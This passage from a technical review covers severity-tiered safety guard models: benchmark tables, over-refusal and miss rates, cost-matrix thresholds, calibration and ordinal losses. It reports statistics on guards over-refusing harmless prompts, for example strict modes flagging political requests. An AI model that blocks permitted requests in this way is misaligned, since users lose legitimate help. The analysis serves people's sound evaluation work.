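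A model can still learn the order of the tiers from its data. Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. If 60% of items with certain features are severe and 40% are moderate, the best prediction for those items is 0.60 severe, 0.40 moderate and 0 safe. Neighbouring tiers usually contain similar texts, so a well-trained model will mostly confuse neighbouring tiers, even though its loss doesn't penalise near mistakes less than distant ones.

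Systems with no ordinal training often behave this way. In the suicide-risk test by Krishnan and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a written prompt, and most of its errors were off by one level. Another prompted system, Gemini Conservative, was right or one level off for 90.7% of posts. But it recognised only 94 of the 212 posts in the most severe level and rated the other 118 too low. A deployment that acts only on the top tier would miss all 118.

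### BingoGuard's results

Yin and colleagues trained BingoGuard-8B on 54,897 examples. Of these, 35,575 are user prompts and 16,722 are responses, all labelled safe or unsafe. The remaining 2,600, less than 5% of the total, were used to teach the model severity levels. Language models wrote the harmful responses, and the researchers favoured those that an early version of the guard had missed. To reduce over-refusals, they also had GPT-4o write harmless prompts containing words such as "kill".

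The table shows the percentage of harmful responses that each guard flagged as unsafe. WildGuard is an open guard trained without severity labels.

| Guard | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 58.6 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 76.5 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 79.4 |

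BingoGuard-8B missed about 9 of the 259 level-4 responses, compared with about 43 for WildGuard and 64 for Llama Guard 3. Those two guards also did slightly worse on level 4 than on level 3, so the most severe content isn't always the easiest to detect. BingoGuard's low detection rate at level 1 is partly deliberate, because its safe/unsafe training left out level 1. A platform that wants to block level 1 would have to rely on BingoGuard's severity prediction.

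These figures say nothing about over-refusal. All 988 responses in the test are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%.

For the severity task, Yin and colleagues report macro F1 and an F1 score for each level.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with five examples | 60.9 | 50.4 | 41.5 | 64.5 | 54.3 |
| BingoGuard trained on severity only | 66.5 | 72.4 | 70.9 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
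| BingoGuard-8B | 73.0 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 78.4 |

BingoGuard outperforms GPT-4o most at severity levels 2 and 3. GPT-4o often classified the mildest and worst responses correctly but had trouble with the boundaries between them. Those boundaries depend on the rubrics, and BingoGuard learned during training where they fall.

The macro F1 of 78.4 probably overstates how well the guard would grade ordinary traffic. The test gives the model the correct topic and its rubric, which a deployed guard would have to work out itself. The test also includes no safe responses that the guard could confuse with harmful ones. In the training data, a response's level also depends on which text generator wrote it, and the test responses come from the same pool of human-checked examples used to train the generators. BingoGuard may therefore recognise each generator's style as well as the severity of the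 content.

Ding and colleagues ran an independent check using their FlexBench responses. They turned BingoGuard's levels into blocking decisions by choosing the best cut-off level for each strictness setting. For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, they chose the best cut-off on the probability of "unsafe" instead.

| F1 on responses | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard-8B, by level | 74.8 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
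| Qwen3Guard-8B, by probability | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 76.6 |
| WildGuard, by probability | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 | 65.3 |

BingoGuard and Qwen3Guard have the same average, but BingoGuard's scores vary less, so explicit levels made it easier to adapt the guard to different platforms. WildGuard's results are worse than they look. Half of the items count as unsafe under the strict setting and 37.5% under the moderate one, so a guard that flagged every response would have F1 scores of 66.7 and 54.5. WildGuard's best threshold in these two settings was therefore almost certainly one that blocks everything, with an over-refusal rate of 100%.

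BingoGuard's levels worked less well on user prompts, where its F1 fell from 81.8 under the strict setting to 68.3 under the loose one. This may be partly because its severity training covered only responses. The loose setting also has a smaller share of unsafe items, which lowers F1.

### Does learning severity improve detection?

Yin and colleagues claim in their abstract that including severity levels in training "significantly enhances detection performance". Their ablation table, which compares guards trained with and without the 2,600 severity examples, doesn't support this.

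| Guard | Average F1 on public response tests | Detection on BingoGuard's own test |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, with severity task | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| 8B, without severity task | 84.5 | 78.9 |
| 3B, with severity task | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| 3B, without severity task | 83.1 | 76.7 |

Removing the severity task changed the 8B guard's two results by less than half a point, one up and one down. The 3B guard did very slightly better without it. Yin and colleagues conclude in the body of the paper that the task has little or no influence on safe/unsafe detection. Adding the safe/unsafe tasks did improve severity classification, raising macro F1 from 69.3 to 78.4.

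The abstract's claim may be true of the data rather than the labels. The ablation removed the severity task but kept the safe/unsafe examples, which included responses written to match levels 2 to 4. When the researchers replaced easy responses with ones the early guard had missed, the 8B guard gained 2.0 points on the public tests and 3.3 on their own. A guard can apparently learn from harmful examples of varying severity without severity labels.

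On SafeAtlas-VL, by contrast, Wang and colleagues got their largest improvement when they switched from training a guard on safe/unsafe labels to training it to write their five level names. This gain was larger than the one from later adding an ordinal component. Two differences may explain the conflict with BingoGuard. Wang and colleagues put a five-level label on all 1.5 million training examples, while BingoGuard's severity labels were a small addition. Their levels also measure how far three other guards agree, so the model can learn from them which safe/unsafe verdicts are doubtful. That information is directly relevant to the safe/unsafe decision, unlike the difference between BingoGuard's levels 3 and 4.

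### Adding a middle class: Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, trained on 1.19 million examples. Operators can run it in strict mode, which treats the middle class, "controversial", as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. Qwen trained the 4B model with and without this class to find out what it contributes. The table gives F1 scores on prompts, with averages calculated from the seven scores.

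| Test | Without "controversial" | With it, strict mode | With it, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | **80.9** |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | **80.2** |
| Aegis | 86.1 | **90.9** | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | **86.6** | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | **99.5** | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | **100.0** | **100.0** | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | **88.5** | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

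Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags plus the controversial items, so it can't miss more harmful prompts than loose mode. Its lower score than loose mode on ToxicChat must therefore come from false alarms, at least by ToxicChat's permissive labels. Loose mode scores lower than strict mode on Aegis, which has a stricter policy, and that gap must come from misses.

Loose mode also lets through some clearly dangerous requests. All 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are harmful, so the number of misses can be calculated from the F1 score. The guard missed one prompt in strict mode, two without the middle class and six in loose mode. An operator who chose loose mode to avoid over-refusals on ordinary chat would therefore miss about five more of every hundred such requests than in strict mode.

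On average, the guard with a middle class did no better than the one without it in either mode. It does better only if its average uses the higher-scoring mode for each test, which raises the average to 89.4. Qwen calculates its main results this way. The 8B model's published average on English prompts is 90.0, but it would be 86.2 using strict mode for every test and 86.3 using loose mode. PolyGuard, a rival guard with only one mode, scored 87.0. The choice of mode matters much less for responses. Qwen3Guard averages 83.6 on these in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, while the best rival scored 79.9.

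Qwen's method is partly justified because the tests follow different policies, and an operator who knows their own policy can pick the mode that suits it. But Qwen picked the mode after seeing the scores, and the rival guards had no second mode. A fairer comparison would give the guard without a middle class two thresholds on its probability of "unsafe", one strict and one loose, and use the better one for each test. Qwen doesn't report this comparison, so we can't tell whether the middle class works better than an adjustable threshold.

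When Ding and colleagues held the mode fixed on five public prompt tests, Qwen3Guard-8B averaged 79.7 in strict mode and 84.0 in loose mode, and BingoGuard averaged 84.4. On responses, all three scored between 87.2 and 87.6. Loose mode also scored higher than strict mode on the four text tests that Wang and colleagues ran, 82.5 to 81.1.

Guards with nearly equal F1 scores can differ widely in how often they flag harmless items. *Exstill* (2026) reports results for a pair of guards called Polyglot-DC, also using the better mode for each test. In these tests, which are the developer's own, the larger guard's F1 for detecting harm was within a point of Qwen3Guard-4B's, but it flagged 9.8% of harmless items, less than half of Qwen3Guard-4B's rate.

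How often Qwen3Guard over-refuses depends heavily on which harmless prompts are in the test. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested the 8B model in strict mode on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, leaving out anything borderline. It caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts, the highest rate among the guards and general-purpose models they tested, and flagged none of the harmless ones. *TWGuard* (2026) reports a test for Taiwan in which strict mode wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. Of these 21 false alarms, 18 concerned politics, including a request to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine. Strict mode seems to cause few false alarms on clear cases, and most of its over-refusals come from topics on which policies differ.

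### What separate classes allow and what they leave to chance

Separate classes suit tiers that don't form a scale. In Qwen3Guard, "Controversial" means that an item is safe under some policies and unsafe under others, which is not a degree of harm. The model can learn what such items look like without placing them halfway between safe and unsafe. A model trained on separate classes can also split its probability between distant tiers when it is uncertain, as model A does, whereas a model that places each item at one point on a line would usually have to favour the tiers in between.

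A rare tier can also have features of its own, which a separate-class model can learn directly if it has enough examples. For instance, the few low-tier items in a dataset might all contain mild swearing. *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) compared several models, some of them ordinal, at predicting the difficulty of exam questions on a scale from 3 to 9. All of them almost never predicted level 6, the rarest in the training data. One ordinal model predicted only levels 3 and 9, so ordinal training doesn't guarantee sensible results either.

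The main over-refusal risk is that the mix of training examples sets the boundary between safe and unsafe. Qwen found that doubling the share of safe examples made a guard more permissive, and it reclassified some borderline items from unsafe to safe. This happens because cross-entropy training matches the guard's predicted probabilities to the class frequencies in its training data. If a guard trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples gives an item a 60% chance of being unsafe, the odds are 3 to 2. With twice as many safe examples, the odds become 3 to 4 and the chance drops to 43%, so the guard allows the same item under the same policy. Too many harmful examples have the opposite effect and cause over-refusals. In BingoGuard's severity data, for example, about a quarter of the examples are level 4, a far higher share than most platforms would see.

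Severe misses depend on the mix in the same way. If model A's training data had contained twice as many severe examples and the same number of others, its probability of "severe" for the item would rise from 0.40 to 0.57 and its probability of "safe" would fall from 0.50 to 0.36, so the severe miss would disappear. Severe examples are usually scarce, however, so they have little influence on the average loss. If 1% of the training examples are severe and the model gives each of them only a 0.10 probability of being severe, they add 0.023 to the average.

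Cross-entropy also doesn't steer the remaining mistakes towards neighbouring tiers. A misjudged severe item may be labelled "moderate" or "safe", depending on which other training texts it resembles. A veiled attack plan that reads like a travel question will tend to be labelled "safe". BingoGuard's F1 scores can't show how often this happens, because a level-4 response labelled level 3 lowers them as much as one labelled level 1.

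## How do unequal costs turn severity into a decision?

A guard trained on separate classes doesn't learn that a severe miss is worse than an over-refusal. The operator can still account for the difference by assigning a cost to each outcome and, for each item, taking the action with the lowest expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) worked out the theory, and recent moderation studies still use it.

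### The rule of least expected cost

A cost matrix gives the cost of each action for each true tier. In this example, the cost of allowing an item rises steeply with its severity.

| | Safe | Low | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Block | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected cost of an action is the sum, over all tiers, of its cost for each tier multiplied by the probability of that tier. In the earlier example, Model A gave an item a probability of 0.50 for safe, 0.05 for low, 0.05 for moderate and 0.40 for severe.

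- Allowing the item costs 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.40 × 50 = 20.3.
- Blocking it costs 0.50 × 2 = 1.0.

The deployment therefore blocks the item, although "safe" is its most probable tier. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

If an item can only be safe or harmful, the rule becomes a threshold. Let p be the probability of harm, c_FN the cost of allowing a harmful item and c_FP the cost of blocking a safe one. Allowing then costs p × c_FN and blocking costs (1 − p) × c_FP, so blocking is cheaper when

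p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The blocking threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. With the costs in the table, the deployment should block an item that is either safe or low when the probability of "low" exceeds 2/3 (67%). The threshold is 2/7 (29%) for an item that is either safe or moderate, and 2/52 (3.8%) for one that is either safe or severe. The more severe the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to justify blocking.

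The matrix also reflects how strict the operator is. Blocking a low item has a cost of 0 in this example, so the operator would block every item known to be low. A more lenient platform could assign a cost of 2 to blocking a low item and 0 to allowing it.

Elkan adds two checks on the costs. A wrong decision should cost more than a right one, and there is never a reason to choose an action that costs at least as much as another for every true tier. Suppose the operator adds a warning label that costs 3 on a safe item and 1 on a harmful one. Blocking costs less for every true tier, so the warning label would never appear.

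All costs also need the same baseline. Elkan criticises the matrix published with a well-known German credit dataset, which assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to lending to a bad one and 0 to the other two outcomes. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the customer is, so both entries for refusal should be equal. The mistake doesn't change any decision here, because the original and corrected matrices both lead the bank to lend when the customer's chance of repaying exceeds 5/6. But it does distort the total costs, which matters when comparing two platforms with different shares of harmful traffic. Decisions do change if an operator includes a cost in only one column. For example, if every block takes staff time, that time belongs in both the severe and safe columns.

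### When a 1% chance decides

Suppose an item has probabilities of 0.90 for safe, 0.06 for low, 0.03 for moderate and 0.01 for severe. Allowing it has an expected cost of 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.71 and blocking it has an expected cost of 1.80, so the deployment allows it. If the operator raises the cost of a severe miss from 50 to 500, the expected cost of allowing the item rises to 5.21, and the deployment blocks it even though it is 90% likely to be safe. The decision changes from allowing to blocking once a severe miss costs more than 159.

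With costs this steep, the decision depends almost entirely on the smallest of the four probabilities. Suppose the guard puts the chance of "severe" at 1% when it is really 0.3%. With the correct figure (and the difference added to "safe"), the expected cost is 1.71 for allowing and 1.81 for blocking, so an error of 0.7 percentage points led to a mistaken refusal. An error in the other direction would let severe content through.

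Such an error would barely change expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, which sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a guard gives "severe" a 1% chance where the truth is 0.1%, the gap is only 0.009, but if allowing a severe item has a cost of 500, that gap adds 4.5 to the expected cost of allowing the item. Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of labelling. If a guard gives 1,000 items a 1% chance of being severe, about 10 should be severe, and someone has to grade all 1,000 to find out whether the number is 10 or 3.

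The mix of training examples can also throw the probabilities off, and Elkan gives a correction for this. If the share of harmful items was b in training and is b′ in deployment, then

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose half of a guard's training examples were harmful and it gives an item a 60% chance of harm. On a platform where only 2% of traffic is harmful, correcting for that lower rate reduces the chance to 3%. An operator who set the blocking threshold at 3.8% but used the uncorrected figure would block the item and many others like it. The correction assumes that safe and harmful items each look the same in training and in deployment, which is doubtful for a guard trained on synthetic text.

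### How good are guards' probabilities?

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guards on about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a number T fitted on labelled data, cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so the original log-odds were several times too extreme.

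Temperature scaling can change a guard's decisions at the low thresholds needed for severe harms. Hu points out that scaling leaves the models' decisions unchanged, which is true at a threshold of 0.5, where the log-odds are zero and stay zero when divided by the temperature. But suppose a guard gives an item a 0.1% chance of harm and the threshold is 3.8%. A temperature of 3 raises that chance to 9%, so the item passes before scaling and is blocked after it.

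Rescaling can't help a guard whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1. Some recent guards write out their reasoning before the verdict, and by then the verdict is almost certain. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were 0 or 1. At a threshold that flagged at most 1% of harmless items, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. A guard trained to give only the label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found the same contrast for text guards. An operator who wants to apply unequal costs may therefore do better with a guard that gives only the label.

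High accuracy doesn't guarantee usable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts the errors that guard models make with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers in its tests, but their confidence was less reliable than the paper's own guard's.

A more basic problem is that some services return only a label, so operators can't set a threshold on the probability behind it. Microsoft's customers, for example, can't choose how sure the classifier has to be before it blocks an item. Operators who can run the model themselves don't have this problem. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets operators set a threshold on the probability that the guard's first word is "unsafe". It argues that this is impossible for guards whose output starts with a fixed heading such as "Safety:", but an operator who can run such a guard can read the probability at the word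 after the heading.

### Choosing a guard, or a human reviewer, by cost

Costs can also decide which guard to use. Hu calculates the expected cost per item as

(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of harmful items and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The models in the test are older open ones, but two of them show the effect clearly. OLMo-2-7B flags 9.8% of harmless items and misses 54.1% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flags 18.6% and misses 8.7%. The table applies Hu's formula to these rates and adds a column for using no guard at all.

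| Share of harmful items | Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Allow everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | **0.05** |
| 1% | 10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | **0.10** |
| 5% | 10 | 0.36 | **0.22** | 0.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.37 | **0.23** | 0.50 |

In the first two rows, allowing everything has a lower cost than using either model. OLMo does beat Qwen in those rows, consistent with Hu's conclusion that OLMo is the better choice when harmful content is rare. But a model that flags a tenth of harmless items does more damage than good when harm is rare and misses have a low cost. Harm is as rare in the last row as in the second, but a miss there has a cost of 50, and Qwen is clearly the best option. These costs are for each model's standard threshold, and an operator with good probability estimates could lower them by moving the threshold.

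A third action, sending the item to a human reviewer, fits into the same framework. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) sets the cost of leaving up a toxic comment at 5, of removing a harmless one at 1, and of a human review at 0.5. If p is the probability that a comment is toxic, leaving it up has an expected cost of 5p and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Review therefore has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.10 and 0.50, and above 0.50 the system should remove the comment.

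Yadav tested this on 142,658 comments with a cheap commercial classifier, using the share of human raters who called a comment toxic as its true probability. The classifier was badly overconfident. On average, only 49% of raters called a comment toxic when the classifier gave it a probability of 0.97. Yadav then compared ways of choosing which comments to send to reviewers, using a cost averaged over all possible amounts of review. Random choice had a cost of 0.546, and perfect choice had a cost of 0.417. Sending the comments with raw scores closest to 0.5 had a cost of 0.504, which seems to show that the classifier's confidence helps in choosing comments for review.

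Choosing the comments with raw scores closest to 0.5 worked largely by luck, because a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a true probability of about 0.24, near the cost threshold of 1/6. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, choosing the comments closest to 0.5 scored 0.554, worse than random. Choosing them by expected cost, the smaller of 5p and 1 − p, scored 0.505 and doesn't rely on a coincidence. An operator who sends "uncertain" items to reviewers should therefore measure uncertainty by distance from the cost threshold, not from 0.5.

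### Putting costs into training

A developer can instead build the costs into the guard's training. The simplest way is to multiply the loss on each example by a weight, so that a severe example might count 25 times as much as a safe one. Another way is to resample the data, repeating examples from one tier or leaving out examples from another. Elkan proved that a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 will decide as if its threshold were c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) if the developer multiplies the number of safe examples by c_FP / c_FN. With costs of 2 and 50, that ratio is 0.04, so the developer keeps one safe example in 25.

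However, rebalancing the training data had little effect on the standard methods of the time, so Elkan recommends training on the data as it is and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities.

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports that rebalancing the training data of logistic regression models did not make them better at ranking patients by risk. Rebalancing did make them strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome, especially when the outcome was rarer. The paper notes that clinical staff can set a threshold to match the costs, which requires accurate probabilities.

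For guards, the danger is counting the costs twice. Suppose a developer gives severe examples 25 times the weight in training, which multiplies the guard's odds of "severe" by about 25. An operator who doesn't know this then sets the threshold at 3.8% because a severe miss is 25 times as bad as an over-refusal. The deployment blocks any item whose true chance of being severe is above 0.16%, as if a severe miss were 625 times as bad.

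### Do weights work in large networks?

The weights may also lose most of their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), most networks labelled about the same share of test images "dog" whatever their weights. The same happened when they deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images, because the networks were large enough to fit the wrong labels too.

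This happens because a network trained with cross-entropy can keep lowering the loss after it classifies every training example correctly, by making its scores more extreme. The loss on an example then shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the correct score exceeds the others. Giving the example a weight of 25 has the same effect as reducing m by ln 25, or about 3.2, which matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they reach 100. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained Byrd and Lipton's finding theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. For simple linear models, the final boundary depends only on where the nearest examples of each class lie, and repeating an example doesn't move it.

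Leaving examples out changes which ones are nearest the decision boundary. This may be why Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class shifted the networks' predictions even when weights did not. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters and so stops the margins from growing without limit, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, another common method, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that L2 regularisation didn't help when one class had far fewer examples, which is normal for severe tiers.

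In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) proposed changing the loss instead. If the loss falls as 1/m, where m is the margin, a weight of 25 has the same effect as dividing m by 25, however large m gets. In their image experiments, the new loss with weights beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Stopping training early also improved results with both losses.

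Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied what weights do before their effect disappears. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits at step 183. With weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70. In a guard's training data, "moderate" and "severe" are often both rare, so the guard may learn the boundary between them last, and weights could help it learn that boundary sooner.

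How far this applies to guards depends on how long developers train them. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, a language model, on judging whether two sentences mean the same. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs (passes through the data), but the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to lose their effect. Weights probably change a guard trained for only a few epochs, but the size of the change depends on when training stops. A developer who sets a weight of 25 therefore can't assume that the guard will behave as if severe misses were 25 times as bad.

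### A test on toxic comments

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, tried several of these methods on 1.8 million online comments. They gave every comment its own cost, calculated from the votes of its annotators:

cost = |ln((toxic votes + 1) / (non-toxic votes + 1))|

A mistake on a comment with a 10–0 vote costs 2.40, and one on a comment with a 6–4 vote costs 0.34. The researchers then measured the share of the total possible cost that each classifier incurred.

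| Training method | Share of possible cost, toxic comments |
|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 1.76% |
| Weighting each example by its cost | 1.79% |
| Standard training with Elkan's threshold | 1.77% |
| Predicting the signed vote score directly | 1.91% |
| Resampling by cost and combining several models | 2.34% |

None of the methods beat standard training on the comments. The ordinary error rate there was 5.3%, about three times the cost-weighted figure, so standard training already made most of its mistakes on comments that divided the annotators. On three other datasets of medical records and images, each method sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Training with costs clearly helped only on artificial data where the inputs almost fully determined the costs.

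The result is weaker evidence against severity costs than it seems. Votes measure how sure annotators are, not how severe the harm is, so the highest costs go to obvious cases. Ordinary classifiers already do best on these, so weighting them more heavily adds little. Kang and Mussmann did not test weights based on severity, which would often favour examples that are hard to recognise.

### Penalising particular mistakes

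Giving an example more weight raises the penalty for every mistake on it, but doesn't make calling a severe item "safe" worse than calling it "moderate". *Every Untrue Label is Untrue in its Own Way* (Resheff, Mandelbaum and Weinshall, 2017) proposes two losses that make this distinction. Let a_j be the penalty for predicting tier j given the true tier, and p_j the probability the model gives to tier j.

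- Bilinear loss: the sum of a_j × p_j
- Log-bilinear loss: the sum of −a_j × ln(1 − p_j)

In this example, the penalty for labeling a severe item "safe" is 10, "low" is 5 and "moderate" is 1. Models A and B from the earlier example both have a cross-entropy of 0.92 on this item, but they differ on the new losses.

| | Cross-entropy | Bilinear | Log-bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (0.50 on "safe") | 0.92 | 5.30 | 7.24 |
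| Model B (0.50 on "moderate") | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.46 |

The log-bilinear loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the bilinear loss does. When the probability a model assigns to a wrong tier rises from 0.50 to 0.99, the bilinear penalty about doubles, while the log-bilinear penalty grows more than sixfold.

Resheff and colleagues combine each new loss with cross-entropy, weighting the new loss by α and cross-entropy by 1 − α. They tested these combinations on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes that form 20 groups, such as reptiles or insects. The penalty was 1 for a wrong class in the right group and 5 for a class in another group, a simple case of costs taken from a label tree.

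| Loss | α | Wrong class | Wrong group | Share of mistakes that stay in the right group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0 | 37.4 | 25.5 | 30.9 |
| Bilinear | 0.50 | **36.9** | **24.0** | 34.6 |
| Bilinear | 0.95 | 44.6 | 28.8 | 35.3 |
| Log-bilinear | 0.50 | 38.5 | 24.5 | 36.6 |
| Log-bilinear | 0.95 | 49.0 | 30.3 | **38.2** |

At α = 0.50, the bilinear loss reduced serious mistakes by 1.4 percentage points without lowering the classifier's overall accuracy. The last column can mislead because it shows only the share of mistakes that stay in the right group. At α = 0.95, that share is larger, but the classifier makes so many more mistakes that the number in the wrong group rises too. A guard developer who looked only at this share could end up with more severe misses than before.

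The bilinear loss also helped a little with rare classes. When the researchers cut 20 classes to 10 training examples each, the model placed 50.1% of images from those classes in the right group at α = 0.50, up from 47.8%.

These losses change what the model's probabilities mean. Suppose 20% of items with certain features are severe and the rest are safe. Under cross-entropy, the best predicted probability that such an item is severe is 0.20. Under an equal mixture of cross-entropy and the bilinear loss, with penalties of 50 for calling a severe item safe and 2 for the reverse, it is 0.91. The guard's output now depends on the penalties as well as on how often such items are severe, and an operator who weighs the two errors differently can't easily remove the penalties' effect.

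### Who sets the costs?

A bank can find many of its costs in its accounts, but there are no standard figures for the cost of a severe miss. Yadav calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment" and reports results for 15 combinations of costs instead of recommending one. Operators can see part of the cost of over-refusals. *TWGuard* reports from deployment that false alarms noticeably worsened users' experience and raised maintenance costs. Operators are less likely to see the cost of a severe miss, which may fall on someone who never used the product.

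Choosing a threshold sets a cost ratio between misses and over-refusals, even if unintentionally. A threshold of 0.5 treats a severe miss and an over-refusal as equally bad. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the Youden index, a common method that maximizes the sum of the share of harmful items caught and the share of safe items allowed. The resulting threshold is optimal only if a miss is (1 − π) / π times as bad as an over-refusal, where π is the share of items that are harmful. On a platform where 2% of items are harmful, that makes a miss 49 times as bad. The paper also gives a stricter threshold, set at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This treats a single miss in the test data as worse than any number of over-refusals, and one mislabelled example could make the guard refuse far more than intended.

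Who chooses the costs also depends on whether they are applied in training or at decision time. The developer chooses the costs trained into a guard, just as it chooses a binary guard's line between safe and unsafe. Operators can set the costs applied at decision time, so a children's service and a forum for crime writers can use different ones. Operators can also publish these costs or change them after an incident.

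Taking the costs from annotators' votes leaves the choice of costs to the annotators. Kang and Mussmann warn that content which affects marginalised groups may divide annotators because few of them belong to those groups. Their formula would then assign a low cost to mistakes on that content. They recommend checking whether low agreement is concentrated on particular groups before using votes as costs.

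## How do ordinal losses encode the order of the tiers?

Ordinal encoding places the tiers on a line and treats a mistake as worse the more tiers it spans, so it doesn't need a separate number for every kind of mistake, as a cost matrix does. A developer can build this order into the model's output, by giving each item a single score on the line, or into the loss, by penalizing distant mistakes more.

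### One score and several cut-points

The statistician Peter McCullagh set out the cumulative threshold model in 1980. It assumes that every item has a hidden level of harm, equal to the model's score z plus random noise. Four tiers need three cut-points, κ₁ < κ₂ < κ₃, and an item belongs to tier k or above if its hidden level is higher than κ_k. This happens when the noise is larger than κ_k − z. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the probability is

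P(tier k or above) = 1 / (1 + e^(κ_k − z))

Suppose the cut-points are 0, 2 and 4, and an item scores 3. Its probability of being low or worse is 0.95, of being moderate or worse 0.73, and of being severe 0.27. Subtracting neighbouring values gives 0.05 for safe, 0.22 for low, 0.46 for moderate and 0.27 for severe. An operator can read the probability for any strictness setting directly from the formula.

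All the tiers share one set of weights, so mild cases also help the model recognise severe ones. Williams and Quiroz (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models*, show this with data from 23 space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. They sorted the flights by the number of times hot gas had damaged the booster joints (none, one or two, three or more) and fitted a score based on temperature and launch date. The model gave a 13% chance of the worst category for a flight at 78°F and a 99.96% chance for Challenger, which launched at 31°F. The coldest earlier launch was at 53°F, so the Challenger figure assumes that the trend continues far outside the data. A guard relies on the same assumption when it grades a kind of attack it has rarely seen.

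Statisticians usually fit this model by maximising the probability of the true tier, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy. The loss is therefore still 0.92 for both model A and model B. The order comes entirely from the single score and its cut-points.

### When one score does not fit every threshold

A single set of weights means that each feature changes the odds by the same factor at every threshold, which is called the proportional odds or parallel lines assumption. Williams and Quiroz give an example where it fails, from a 2012 survey that asked 2,159 people in Britain how far they agreed, on five levels, that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Each step up in difficulty with household income multiplied the odds of answering anything above "strongly disagree" by 0.38, but the odds of answering "strongly agree" by 0.96. The model with a single weight averaged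 the effects across thresholds to a factor of 0.90, which was not statistically significant, so it hid the strong effect at the "strongly disagree" end of the scale.

In harm grading, a feature's effect could change sign between thresholds. Swearing makes a text more likely to be at least mildly harmful, but the most dangerous texts, such as instructions for a poison, are often calm and technical. Suppose swearing multiplies the odds of "low or worse" by 4.5 and the odds of "severe" by 0.6. A model with one weight for swearing has to use the same factor for both. If that factor is 1.6, the model overestimates the chance that angry but harmless rants are severe, which leads to over-refusals, and underestimates that chance for calm instructions, which leads to severe misses.

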